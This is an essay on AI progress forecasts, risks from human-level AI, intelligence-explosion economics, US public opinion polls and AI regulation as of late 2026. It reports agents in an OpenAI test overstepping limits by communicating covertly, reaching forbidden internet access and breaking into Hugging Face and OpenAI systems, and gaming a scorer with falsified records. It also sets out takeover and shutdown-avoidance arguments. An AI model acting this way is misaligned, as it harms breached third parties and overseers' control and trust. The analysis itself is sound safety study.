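Even people who follow AI closely have underestimated its progress. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra predicted that by the end of the year, METR's longest 50% time horizon would be 24 hours, meaning that an AI would succeed half the time at tasks that take a human expert that long. Less than two months later she called her forecasts for software much too conservative, because Claude Opus 4.6 was already at about 12 hours. Another group forecast the time horizon for AI working without writing out its reasoning. Their median prediction was that it could pass seven minutes by 2028.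 *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates that Astra probably reached 15 to 40 minutes in 2026.

### Forecasts that were too high

In 1965 Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. He was wrong by at least four decades. Early programs could prove theorems and play board games, and he assumed that the rest of human ability would soon follow.

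In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton said it was obvious that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. In 2025 he said he had meant only the analysis of images and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. Even if he was right about image analysis, a radiologist's job also includes talking to patients, advising other doctors and taking legal responsibility for a diagnosis.

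Driverless cars took longer than their developers expected. In 2015 Chris Urmson, who ran Google's project, said his team was determined that his eleven-year-old son would not need a driving licence at sixteen. In 2019 Elon Musk said he was "very confident" that Tesla would have robotaxis the following year. Google's project, by then called Waymo, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in 2020, but only in part of the Phoenix area. Tesla began a small service with safety monitors in 2025. Cars could drive well on most roads long before they could handle the rare situations that cause accidents.

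*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, was too high as a forecast but still useful. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the project's own review, found that quantitative measures were advancing at about 65% of the predicted pace, while most of the other predictions were on schedule. At that rate, the scenario's 30 months of progress would take about 46 months. Naam notes that the original forecast had AI completing software tasks several months long by late 2026, far beyond anything the company data show. But according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a twofold speed-up in AI progress was several months ahead of the scenario.

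In these examples, people usually underestimated how soon AI would pass a particular test and overestimated how soon it would do a whole job. If the pattern is general, forecasters should predict earlier dates for AI to pass current benchmarks, without assuming that the matching occupations will disappear at the same time. But these examples are not a random sample, because people remember and retell spectacular mistakes more often than forecasts that were about right.

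### When people now expect human-level AI

Current forecasts of human-level AI are decades apart, partly because the definitions differ. On Metaculus, a public forecasting site, the "first general AI system" must pass a two-hour conversational test, do well at exam questions and programming, and use a robot to assemble a model car. Metaculus also has a "weakly general" question, with easier tests and no robot. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel considers an AI that is better than 90% of the professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation.

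| Forecast | What AI must do | 50% date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, July 2026 | Pass the "weakly general" tests | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | Pass the "first general AI system" tests | October 2032 |
| Grace and colleagues' survey, December 2024 | Do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2042 |
| Forecasting Research Institute superforecasters, 2026 | Beat 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047 (if before 2100) |
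| Forecasting Research Institute experts, April–May 2026 | The same | 2050 (if before 2100) |
| Grace and colleagues' survey, December 2024 | Be able to take over every occupation | 2098 |

The institute's dates look earlier than they are because they are conditional on AGI existing before 2100. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree this had happened, so the 2050 date amounts to roughly a 40% chance of AGI by then. Based on recent benchmark results, the institute thinks its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

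Forecast dates have also moved earlier. According to O'Neill and colleagues, Metaculus forecasters expected the first general AI system in 2062 when asked in 2020, but by April 2026 they expected it in 2032. Well-calibrated forecasters shouldn't expect to keep revising in the same direction, because if they can predict the next revision, they should make it now. But one long shift doesn't prove that another will follow, and a slowdown in computing or a lack of progress on judgement could move the dates later.

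None of the dates in the table account for METR's findings at Anthropic. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi reports that several forecasters, including the AI Futures Project, revised their expectations in November 2026. thezvi puts the chance of an AI that can fully automate AI research arriving in 2027 at somewhat below 50%, and advises people to make plans that work whether it arrives that year or much later.

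## Why machines at human level could carry risks of their own

A machine that equalled a skilled person would be no cleverer than millions of people. Any risks it carried that those people don't would have to come from how software differs from a person, how quickly such machines might improve, or what they would try to do.

### What software adds

Raising and educating an adult takes about twenty years, but a trained model can be copied as quickly as any other file of its size. A company that had one competent AI engineer could therefore have as many as its chips could run. A thief who copied the file could run them too, and the company could never be sure it had recovered every copy.

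A model also runs faster on better chips, up to a limit set by how quickly the chips move data. At ten times human speed, it would do ten days of a person's thinking in one day, which matters most when an opponent has to respond quickly, as in a cyberattack. It wouldn't need rest either. A full-time employee works about 2,000 of the 8,760 hours in a year, so a system that never stopped would work as many hours as more than four employees.

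A developer can train a model once and install the result in every copy the same day, whereas people have to learn a trade one by one. But the copies share the model's faults as well as its skills, so a bad tendency that training failed to remove would be present in all of them.

Developers can also pause, examine and edit a model, which mostly favours the people in charge. They can put it through roughly the same situation a thousand times to see whether it ever steals, which no employer can do with an employee. But editing could make even obedient machines dangerous. Dictators have always depended on soldiers and officials who might refuse an order, and someone who controlled enough copies of a model could train them never to refuse.

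### How large a workforce

The computers that train a model can also run it. Grok 4's training took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. A cluster that did this much computing in 100 days, or 8.64 × 10^6 seconds, would have an average speed of

5 × 10^26 / (8.64 × 10^6) ≈ 6 × 10^19 FLOP per second

If a human-level system needs 10^15 FLOP per second, Carlsmith's middle estimate for the brain, the cluster could run about 58,000 of them at once. Running round the clock, they would work as many hours as about 250,000 full-time employees. Fewer would run if memory ran short or the chips worked less efficiently than in training.

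Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, estimated a far larger number in his 2022 post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*. He calculated that the amount of computing used to train the first human-level system could also run several hundred million copies of it for a year. He assumed that training would take 10^30 FLOP, 2,000 times as much as Grok 4's training took, and that each copy would need 10^14 FLOP per second. The table converts both results to copies running for a full year so that they can be compared.

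| Training compute (FLOP) | Speed of each copy (FLOP per second) | Copies for one year |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^26 | 10^15 | 16,000 |
| 5 × 10^26 | 10^14 | 160,000 |
| 10^30 | 10^15 | 32 million |
| 10^30 (Karnofsky) | 10^14 | 320 million |

The more computing it takes to train the first human-level system, the more copies its owner can run as soon as it is finished. People who think human-level AI needs far more computing than today's models have reason to expect it later, but they should also expect more copies of it when it arrives.

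Karnofsky's 300 million AI systems would outnumber the American armed forces, including reserves, by more than 100 to one. He argues that they could defeat humanity without being any cleverer than people, if for some reason they tried to. He compares them to a huge and growing number of highly skilled humans on another planet who attack civilisation over the internet. Switching off the servers might not stop them, he argues, because they could first recruit human allies and acquire computers elsewhere, and by then they might be running much of the economy.

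In his post, he deliberately doesn't discuss why the machines would want to do this. He also moves quickly from the number of machines to the power they would have. A company that suddenly had 300 million new workers would need useful jobs for them, and many jobs depend on laboratories, permits or customers, which can't be increased as easily. With 58,000 copies, the machines would be comparable to a large company rather than to humanity.

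### Machines that build better machines

The number of copies might matter most in AI research. In 1965 Irving John Good imagined a machine that far surpassed every person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. He thought an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

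A large enough number of human-level machines doing AI research might start the same process that Good described for a superintelligent machine. In September 2026, 22 researchers, including Hinton, Bengio and senior scientists at OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta, published a paper about this possibility. *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a summary by the research organisation GovAI, explains that only thousands of people now do leading-edge AI research, and that full automation could add the equivalent of millions more. The paper uses "intelligence explosion" to mean years of AI progress compressed into months or less.

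InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), a Greek news report, lists the dangers described in a paper by 22 researchers on a possible "intelligence explosion". New abilities, including some that help people start pandemics or attack power grids, could arrive faster than society can adapt. Humans could permanently lose control of systems that automated research had made very powerful. A small lead in AI could grow into a decisive advantage for one company or state, and even the prospect of such an advantage could lead to war. The researchers also give reasons why the explosion might not happen, such as limited hardware, research tasks that are hard to automate, and diminishing returns.

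The companies' own figures are the main evidence that AI is taking over AI research. According to GovAI, Anthropic reported in August 2026 that its systems completed 26% of its internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. But Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings. OpenAI reported in September that its systems routinely completed research tasks that would take its staff days. Its agents succeeded without help on only about a third of tasks of four to eight hours, so they must have had a good deal of human help with the longer ones.

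If the trend continues, AI could within two years carry out most research projects that now take months, according to *AI가 AI 개발하는 시대⋯석학들 "지능 폭발, 인류 위협"* (정, 2026), a Korean news report on the paper.

### Is the process self-sustaining?

Automated research doesn't guarantee an explosion, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, worked out how strong the feedback must be. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI progress keeps speeding up without any growth in outside inputs, such as human researchers or computing power. Their condition has the form

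r × x × k > 1

Here r, the return to research, is the percentage growth in algorithmic efficiency for each 1% growth in research effort. Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability developers get from a given amount of training compute. The second factor, x, is the proportion by which one extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raises research effort. The third, k, is the number of points the index gains when algorithmic efficiency rises by a factor of about 2.7.

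Cunningham and colleagues take r to be 1, because both efficiency and research effort seem to have roughly tripled each year. They estimate k at 6.5. The acceleration therefore sustains itself if x is more than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

To estimate x, they compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. More recently, Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, well below 15%.

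The strength of the feedback is then about 0.09 × 6.5, or 0.6. Suppose an outside boost to research raises efficiency by 1%. The resulting better AI raises it by another 0.6%, then 0.36%, and so on, for a total of 2.5%. Feedback below the threshold can therefore speed up progress a lot but cannot sustain it. METR later found that the pace of progress at Anthropic had nearly doubled, which is compatible with this.

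Both sides of the comparison are uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, but they also expect x to rise as AI improves. The threshold depends on r, and one estimate they cite has algorithmic efficiency growing tenfold a year instead of threefold. If research effort still tripled, r would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to 7%, below their estimate of x. If efficiency tripled but effort grew ninefold, the threshold would rise to 31%. "Not yet self-sustaining" is therefore a reasonable best guess, but the data can't rule out the opposite.

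A shortage of chips could also weaken the feedback. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. A million artificial researchers would need chips to run on and more chips to test their ideas. They might also speed up only work that a computer can check, such as making code run faster, while AI's broader abilities lag.

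The philosopher David Thorstad makes diminishing returns a main part of his case in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*. By 2014, keeping up Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, took about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. He also doubts that doubling a machine's computing power comes close to doubling its intelligence.

The condition above already accounts for diminishing returns, since they lower r. They would prevent an explosion only if research effort couldn't grow fast enough to offset them. An 18-fold increase over some forty years is about 7% a year, and a workforce that companies can copy might grow much faster than that. Thorstad's argument about bottlenecks is stronger, because the copied researchers would still need chips for their experiments.

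Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, emphasises how long each round of the feedback loop takes. If each round takes six months and doubles efficiency, efficiency quadruples every year, which is fast but still exponential growth. For growth to become infinite in a finite time, the rounds would have to keep getting shorter, for instance six months, then three, then one and a half, so that together they took only a year. The time needed for training runs and experiments makes that implausible. But an explosion in GovAI's sense doesn't require infinite growth, and a few years' progress in a few months could be enough to overwhelm a regulator.

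These risks do not make rapid progress bad in itself. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* expects it to bring longer healthy lives and great material abundance if people can manage the dangers. The paper treats an AI takeover as only one of those dangers.

### Why a machine might resist its owners

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that even a robot built to play chess could be dangerous without careful design. It would do better at chess with more computing power, and it couldn't play at all if somebody switched it off. It would therefore have reasons to acquire resources and resist shutdown, even though nobody had given it either goal.

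The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalised this in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He argued that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, so a very intelligent machine needn't be kind. He also argued that machines with many different final goals would have reason to pursue the same intermediate ones, including surviving, keeping their final goals unchanged, improving their abilities and gaining resources.

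A simple calculation shows why an AI system could have a reason to prevent its own shutdown. Suppose a system has a 90% chance of completing its task if it keeps running, and a 20% chance that its operators will switch it off first. Its overall chance of success is 0.8 × 90%, or 72%. If it disables the switch, the chance rises to 90%. The calculation is the same whether the task is curing a disease or making paperclips.

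The calculation assumes that completing the task is the system's only goal. If staying within its instructions is also a strong enough goal, the system will leave the switch alone. Developers try to train their models to have this second goal. Omohundro's and Bostrom's followers worry that training might produce a system that behaves well in every tested situation but differently in some untested one. A human employee who badly wants to finish a project has the same incentive to avoid dismissal, but one employee can rarely do much to prevent it.

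In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2022) turned the argument into a chain of premises about the period up to 2070 and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones hold.

| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| People can affordably build AI that makes plans, understands its situation and outperforms the best humans at tasks that bring power | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and use it | 80% |
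| Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that do but still look attractive | 40% |
| Some systems in use seek power in ways that do enormous damage | 65% |
| The problem grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

These multiply to about 5%. Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) gives scientific research, military strategy, engineering and persuasion as examples of tasks that bring power.

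As in the case for underreaction, doubts about each premise compound, so the result depends heavily on the probabilities the reader assigns. Carlsmith warns that people hesitate to assign very high probabilities, so adding premises tends to lower the total whatever the facts. He also regards an estimate based on these premises as a lower bound, because a catastrophe could happen without all of them being true. The chain is most useful for showing where people disagree. Narayanan and Kapoor, for example, would assign a very low probability to the premise about permanent loss of power, because they expect people to limit what AI systems can do.

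### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software, without many of its usual safeguards. Agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages, reached the internet, and broke into Hugging Face's systems, where they obtained limited private data. They also broke into part of OpenAI's own research network. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), no human directed these actions.

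METR sent two of its staff and a Redwood Research employee to investigate at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

The evidence for the agents' motives comes from their written reasoning. According to an early account in Fortune (2026), they were looking for answers to the test. METR found that they had soon worked out how to produce the answers but expected the automatic scorer to reject any obtained improperly. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about how the scorer worked. But the scorer made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their results.

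The agents' behavior supports part of the argument about goals. Nobody had given them the goal of getting access or information, but they pursued both because both seemed useful. OpenAI reports that some stopped working on their own tasks and collected whatever might help the group. About 7% of the transcripts METR examined contained false records of what an agent had done. The falsifications METR saw were small tests, and when the agents gave a reason, it was to fool the scorer rather than people.

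The incident gives much less support to the idea that AI systems will try to survive. Several agents volunteered for experiments that ended their runs, so others could learn from the result. An agent that cares about the group may still help the group resist shutdown, but METR didn't report agents resisting shutdown.

The incident also shows that copies can work together. Agents divided up the work, gave each other assignments and built on each other's discoveries. METR looked at 533 agents that had been using the message board for some time, and over 90% of them quickly joined the attack once it began. Many had recognised that it was outside their instructions. Some agents refused, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data.

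The break-in is weaker evidence about how AI behaves under normal conditions. OpenAI had told the agents to find ways into software, and none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Training had also rewarded some earlier cheating. In a later test, the instructions and software used in the public version of ChatGPT made a model over 100 times less likely to compromise the systems around it. OpenAI calculates that its monitoring system would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in if it had been running on these tests.

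Human mistakes therefore played a large part. An OpenAI team had noticed agents exchanging messages and using forbidden internet access in late May, but the people in charge of the later security response didn't realise what this meant. Better precautions might have prevented this incident, as they might have prevented many industrial accidents. But a safeguard is not very reassuring if it depends on a busy company always remembering to turn it on.

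METR's team spent six days at OpenAI and used AI to read most of the enormous transcripts. Its agreement with OpenAI did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, both of which are important for predicting the next incident.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, gave her personal view in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. Compared with cheating by AI systems six months earlier, the incident felt to her "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She expected that within another six months, agents would probably be able to set up a hidden, lasting operation inside an AI company. If they wanted to, they could then draw newer models into it and gradually gain control of the company's research.

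Several readers of her post doubted this. One asked how a takeover would happen, since most of the possible mechanisms seemed out of reach in six months. Another suggested that the agents were just trying very hard to complete their tasks, and that communication and concealment had become useful for doing so. That is probably true of July, but it is hardly an objection to Bostrom and Omohundro's argument, which never depended on malice. Cotra's "50%" is better understood as a measure of how surprised she was, because nobody knows how long the path to a takeover is.

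Other experts have become more worried. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, had long expected that AI would develop fairly gradually and that people would make it safe. But in September 2026 he warned of a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026).

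### Is the danger unique?

A large nuclear war could kill hundreds of millions of people, so the scale of the possible harm from human-level AI is not new. Most of the properties that make such AI worrying also have precedents.

| Property | Nuclear weapons | Pandemic diseases | Corporations | Human-level AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplies quickly | No | Yes | No | Yes, if chips are available |
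| Makes plans | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Adapts to countermeasures | No | Yes, by mutation | Yes | Yes |
| Can act without human cooperation | No | Yes | No | Possibly |
| Is useful enough that few want to ban it | Mostly no | No | Yes | Yes |

Corporations are the closest comparison to human-level machines. They pursue goals that no single employee chose, outlive their founders, and sometimes hide what they know, as tobacco companies did about cancer. Society has learned to live with them, though sometimes slowly. But corporations are made up of people, who can refuse an order, talk to a journalist or go on strike. A company whose workers were all copies of one model would largely lose that protection against misconduct.

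The risk from human-level machines would be unique only in that they could both plan and multiply rapidly. A virus multiplies without anyone's permission but cannot plan ahead, and a missile doesn't look for a way around a treaty. The nearest precedent may be human societies that overwhelmed others with greater numbers or better technology, although people multiply far more slowly than software can be copied.

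Governments control nuclear weapons partly by controlling enriched uranium and plutonium, which are scarce and hard to make. Large clusters of AI chips are also scarce, and they are hard to hide, so a similar approach could work for AI training. Controlling chips works less well once a model has been trained, because someone with a copy may need far fewer chips to run it.

### Kelly's five assumptions

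Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, argued in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017) that fear of superintelligence depends on five assumptions for which he saw no evidence.

| Assumption | Kelly's objection | Possible reply |
|---|---|---|
| AI is already getting smarter than people at an exponential rate | Intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" means little | A machine can still do each of the relevant tasks better |
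| AI will become general-purpose, as human minds are | Human minds are specialised too | The risk requires only the range of skills that people have |
| Silicon can reproduce human intelligence | Thinking depends on its material, so a close copy would be too expensive | The machine has to do the work, not copy the thinking |
| Intelligence can grow without limit | Its limit may not be far above human level | Many human-level copies need no further growth |
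| Superintelligence could solve most problems | Progress also takes experiments, which need time | Some harm, such as a cyberattack, needs few experiments |

Kelly's objections are strongest against Good's idea of an intelligence explosion. If intelligence has many dimensions with a limit on each, self-improvement might speed up some abilities and leave others almost unchanged, much as Cunningham and colleagues think possible. The objections do little to weaken Karnofsky's argument, which doesn't depend on intelligence above human level. Kelly's point about experiments applies to both risks and benefits, because a machine that has to wait for laboratory results would be slower to develop a weapon as well as a cure.

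### Could AI systems check one another?

Karnofsky thinks that having AI spread across many companies and governments would help against one rogue system, which others could perhaps stop before it got far. He thinks it would not help if most AI systems had goals that differed from people's and were willing to cooperate with one another. The outcome would then depend on how the total number and resources of AI systems compared with those of people.

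How well the checks work depends on whether the systems fail independently. Suppose each monitor misses 20% of dangerous actions. Five monitors with unrelated weaknesses would all miss the same action 0.2^5 of the time, or about once in 3,000. Five copies of one monitor with identical weaknesses would miss it 20% of the time, the same as a single copy.

The Hugging Face agents are a discouraging example, since objections from a few did not stop the rest. But these agents came from one company, had similar training, and could talk to each other freely. OpenAI's monitoring system, which had no task of its own to complete, recognised the dangerous activity when OpenAI tested it on the records afterwards. This suggests that AI monitors should have separate training and no way to communicate with the systems they watch.

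People may have little choice but to rely on them. Dawn Song, a vice-president for AI research at Meta and one of the 22 authors, says monitoring AI agents is already beyond human ability, according to 정. No human reader could have kept up with 1,200 agents as they worked.

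## How large the response has been

By December 2026 most Americans thought AI was developing too fast, several governments had binding rules for developers, and leading companies had paused parts of their work. That year, four American companies planned to spend about $725 billion, much of it on data centres for AI.

### How worried Americans are

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, released on 30 September 2026, found that 38% of Americans were very concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival and 35% were somewhat concerned, which gives the headline figure of 73%. Someone who puts the chance at only one in a hundred could reasonably choose "somewhat concerned".

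Stricter wording gives lower figures. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll of 2,545 adults, taken from 9 to 13 October, in which 33% said the growth of AI brings a high risk of human extinction. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) describes a Politico survey from mid-September in which 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity and another 20% saw a significant risk. The strongest answers in the three polls drew 38%, 33% and 37%. About a third of Americans seem seriously worried about extinction, and many more are uneasy about it.

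Extinction still came last among the five risks in the ABC poll.

| Possible result of the growth of AI | Share who see a high risk |
|---|---|
| AI hacks secure computer systems | 73% |
| Many jobs disappear | 65% |
| People can no longer make their own decisions without AI | 62% |
| Economic inequality increases | 54% |
| Humans become extinct | 33% |

In the Quinnipiac poll, 52% of Americans were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% were more concerned about AI agents acting by themselves.

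In a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, 64% of respondents said AI was developing "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). An Economist/YouGov poll in May had found 71% for "too fast", according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). The difference could easily come from the samples and the wording, so it isn't good evidence that worry fell over the summer.

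Since 2021, the Pew Research Center (2026) has asked people, in nearly identical wording, whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both.

| Date | More concerned | More excited | Equally both |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 18% | 45% |
| December 2022 | 38% | 15% | 46% |
| August 2023 | 52% | 10% | 36% |
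| August 2024 | 51% | 11% | 38% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 10% | 38% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 9% | 37% |

Concern about AI rose sharply in the months after ChatGPT came out, then stayed level for three years while the length of coding tasks that AI could complete grew from minutes to many hours. People may have reacted early to this trend, or they may have been reacting to the arrival of chatbots instead. A poll from August 2023 also suggests that concern was high early on. According to Public Citizen (2026), a group that campaigns for regulation, the poll showed that 72% of voters already wanted to slow AI development down.

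Pew ran its latest survey before AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 and before the warnings from AI researchers in September. Quinnipiac asked a different question both before and after those events. In March, 55% of respondents thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points from a year earlier, according to Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). In September, 53% did. The news had hardly changed what people expected for themselves, although it may have changed what they expected for humanity.

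### What they want done, and how much they care

Support for regulation is broad. In the September Quinnipiac poll, 86% wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. In the ABC poll, two thirds said the federal government was doing too little to regulate AI, and only 22% thought it was doing about the right amount. Among Republicans, 54% said it was doing too little.

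Support for a halt depends heavily on the answers people can choose from. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for a pause, reported the highest support.

| Survey | Choice | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Four options on the pace of development | 30% stop until safety can be evaluated, 47% slow down |
| Politico, September 2026 | Pause to reduce risks, or continue | 48% pause, 31% continue |
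| Future of Life Institute, 2025 | An immediate pause until developers prove safety | Just under two thirds in favour |

Many people who would otherwise support a pause seem to choose slowing down when a poll offers that option, and the CBS News poll fits this pattern. A campaigner who says most Americans want a pause and a company that says most don't can therefore both cite a real poll.

Few Americans name AI when asked an open question about the country's most important problem. According to Gallup's *Most Important Problem*, 1% mentioned the advance of computers or technology in September 2026, while 30% mentioned government and poor leadership and 13% the cost of living. Respondents could give more than one answer. The figure for technology hadn't risen above 1% since at least March. Some people who fear for their jobs because of AI may have answered "unemployment" instead, but only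 1% gave that answer.

The economy was the top issue for about four in ten voters in the November midterm elections, and the state of democracy for about three in ten, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026). In an exit poll cited in the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), 56% called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. The results are compatible, because a voter can have several major factors but only one top issue. The exit poll also combined AI with data centres, and people can oppose a data centre because of their electricity bill without having an opinion about superintelligence.

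Most of the polls that politicians and campaigners cite are American, and opinion elsewhere can differ greatly. Pew put a similar question to people in 25 countries in 2025. Half of Americans were more concerned than excited, compared with 19% of Indians and 16% of South Koreans. Stanford's *AI Index Report 2025* cites a 2024 Ipsos survey in which 83% of Chinese respondents thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans. Online surveys in poorer countries tend to reach richer and more urban people, which may exaggerate the gap. Still, "society" does not have one level of concern, and a country's level is a poor guide to its laws. China has stricter rules on launching a chatbot than the United States does, even though its respondents were more positive about AI.

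### What the law already requires

The table shows the main laws that apply to the developers of general-purpose AI.

| Place | Who must comply | Main duties | Can officials stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Developers of general-purpose models, with extra duties above 10^25 FLOP | Assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, protect the model from theft | Yes |
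| California | Large developers of models above 10^26 FLOP | Publish a safety plan and follow it, report critical incidents, protect whistleblowers | No |
| New York (from January 2027) | Large developers of the most advanced models | Publish a safety plan, report incidents within 72 hours | No |
| China | Companies that offer generative AI to the public | Pass a security assessment and register, control and label content | Yes |

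GPT-4, trained with about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, would be above the European threshold but below the Californian one. Grok 4 would be above both. The EU can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue, which is $600 million for a company with revenue of $20 billion, while California's limit is $1 million per violation.

The EU has also delayed part of its AI Act. The duties for "high-risk" uses, such as software that selects job applicants, were due to apply in August 2026. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will now start in December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the use. Separate extra rules for the largest general-purpose models have applied since August 2025.

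China's rules mainly cover the content AI produces for the public. Newer rules on services that imitate a human companion took effect in July 2026. They evidently have force, since ByteDance and Alibaba planned to disable some humanlike agents before the deadline, according to the South China Morning Post. But a system that complies with every content rule can still be dangerous inside the company that built it.

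### Bills before Congress

The United States has no federal law that makes developers test their most powerful models or report accidents. Several bills would change this.

The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to be able to shut down their most powerful systems. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), it covers systems that used over $100 million of computing in training and earned at least $500 million in the previous year from use by others. Companies would have to report serious incidents within 15 days. The Department of Homeland Security could then order a slowdown or shutdown, and fine a company $20 million a day for defying an emergency order.

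Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in. As written, the bill might not have applied to the break-in, which began during an internal test involving an unreleased model. The bill covers systems that companies offer to others and excludes incidents during structured testing.

The FRONTIER Act, another bipartisan bill, goes further in this respect. It would require independent audits, continuing safety assessments and incident reports. It would also let the commerce secretary suspend the development or internal use of a model that posed "an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring.

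The main dispute over the FRONTIER Act is about how far it should override state laws. The original version would stop states from adding new duties on transparency, audits and incident reports. Lori Trahan, its Democratic co-author, now wants to override only state laws weaker than the federal one. She also wants audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build new models with little human involvement. Jay Obernolte, her Republican co-author, had not agreed to the changes by the end of November, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

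Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban superintelligence. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that their bill would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. Companies would then submit their plans before building a system and would need approval before releasing it. Casar said the pause would not cover all AI, and that he looked forward to medical breakthroughs.

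The bill's reach would depend heavily on its definitions. Its criteria for superintelligence include the ability to speed up AI research and to get into secured systems without permission. It would also ban systems with "precursor characteristics", such as the capacity to deceive humans. If any one of these were enough, the ban might apply to existing systems that fall well short of what most people call superintelligence. The Alliance for Secure AI, which favours regulation, praised the sponsors but wanted a more measured approach.

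Two senators from opposite parties, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, asked for a vote in September on a federal programme to evaluate AI systems. They wrote that "Industry-led evaluations are not enough" (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). The Speaker of the House signalled that his chamber would not act on AI before the elections, and President Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax.

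### The November elections

Democrats won both chambers, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. They promised investigations of AI companies. More than two dozen House members from both parties joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. But most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats would need at least four Republicans. Overriding a presidential veto takes two thirds of each chamber, so they would need at least 11 Republican senators and about 30 House Republicans.

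The elections had a more direct effect on data centres. Voters across the country passed over 40 ballot measures to restrict them, according to Crowell & Moring. These results are consistent with the polls. In May, Jones (2026) reported in *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* that seven in ten Americans opposed having one nearby, including 48% of Americans who were strongly opposed. In the ABC poll in October, 72% opposed local data centres and 66% opposed new ones anywhere in the country.

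The Senate responded to this concern soon after the elections, voting 73 to 25 on 9 November to advance a bill that would, among other things, protect households from higher electricity costs caused by data centres. Tighter limits on chip exports to China might also pass before the new Congress meets in January, but neither measure would require developers to test their models.

### What developers have done

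In August 2026 OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of the reinforcement learning it uses to prepare its latest models for release. It also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its post *Path to Astra*. Anthropic stopped outside cybersecurity tests of its models and paused some riskier training for several weeks. In late September, after an agent had got round limits on its internet access, OpenAI said it would pause other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press (2026) reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models* that the company would resume training only once it was confident in additional safeguards.

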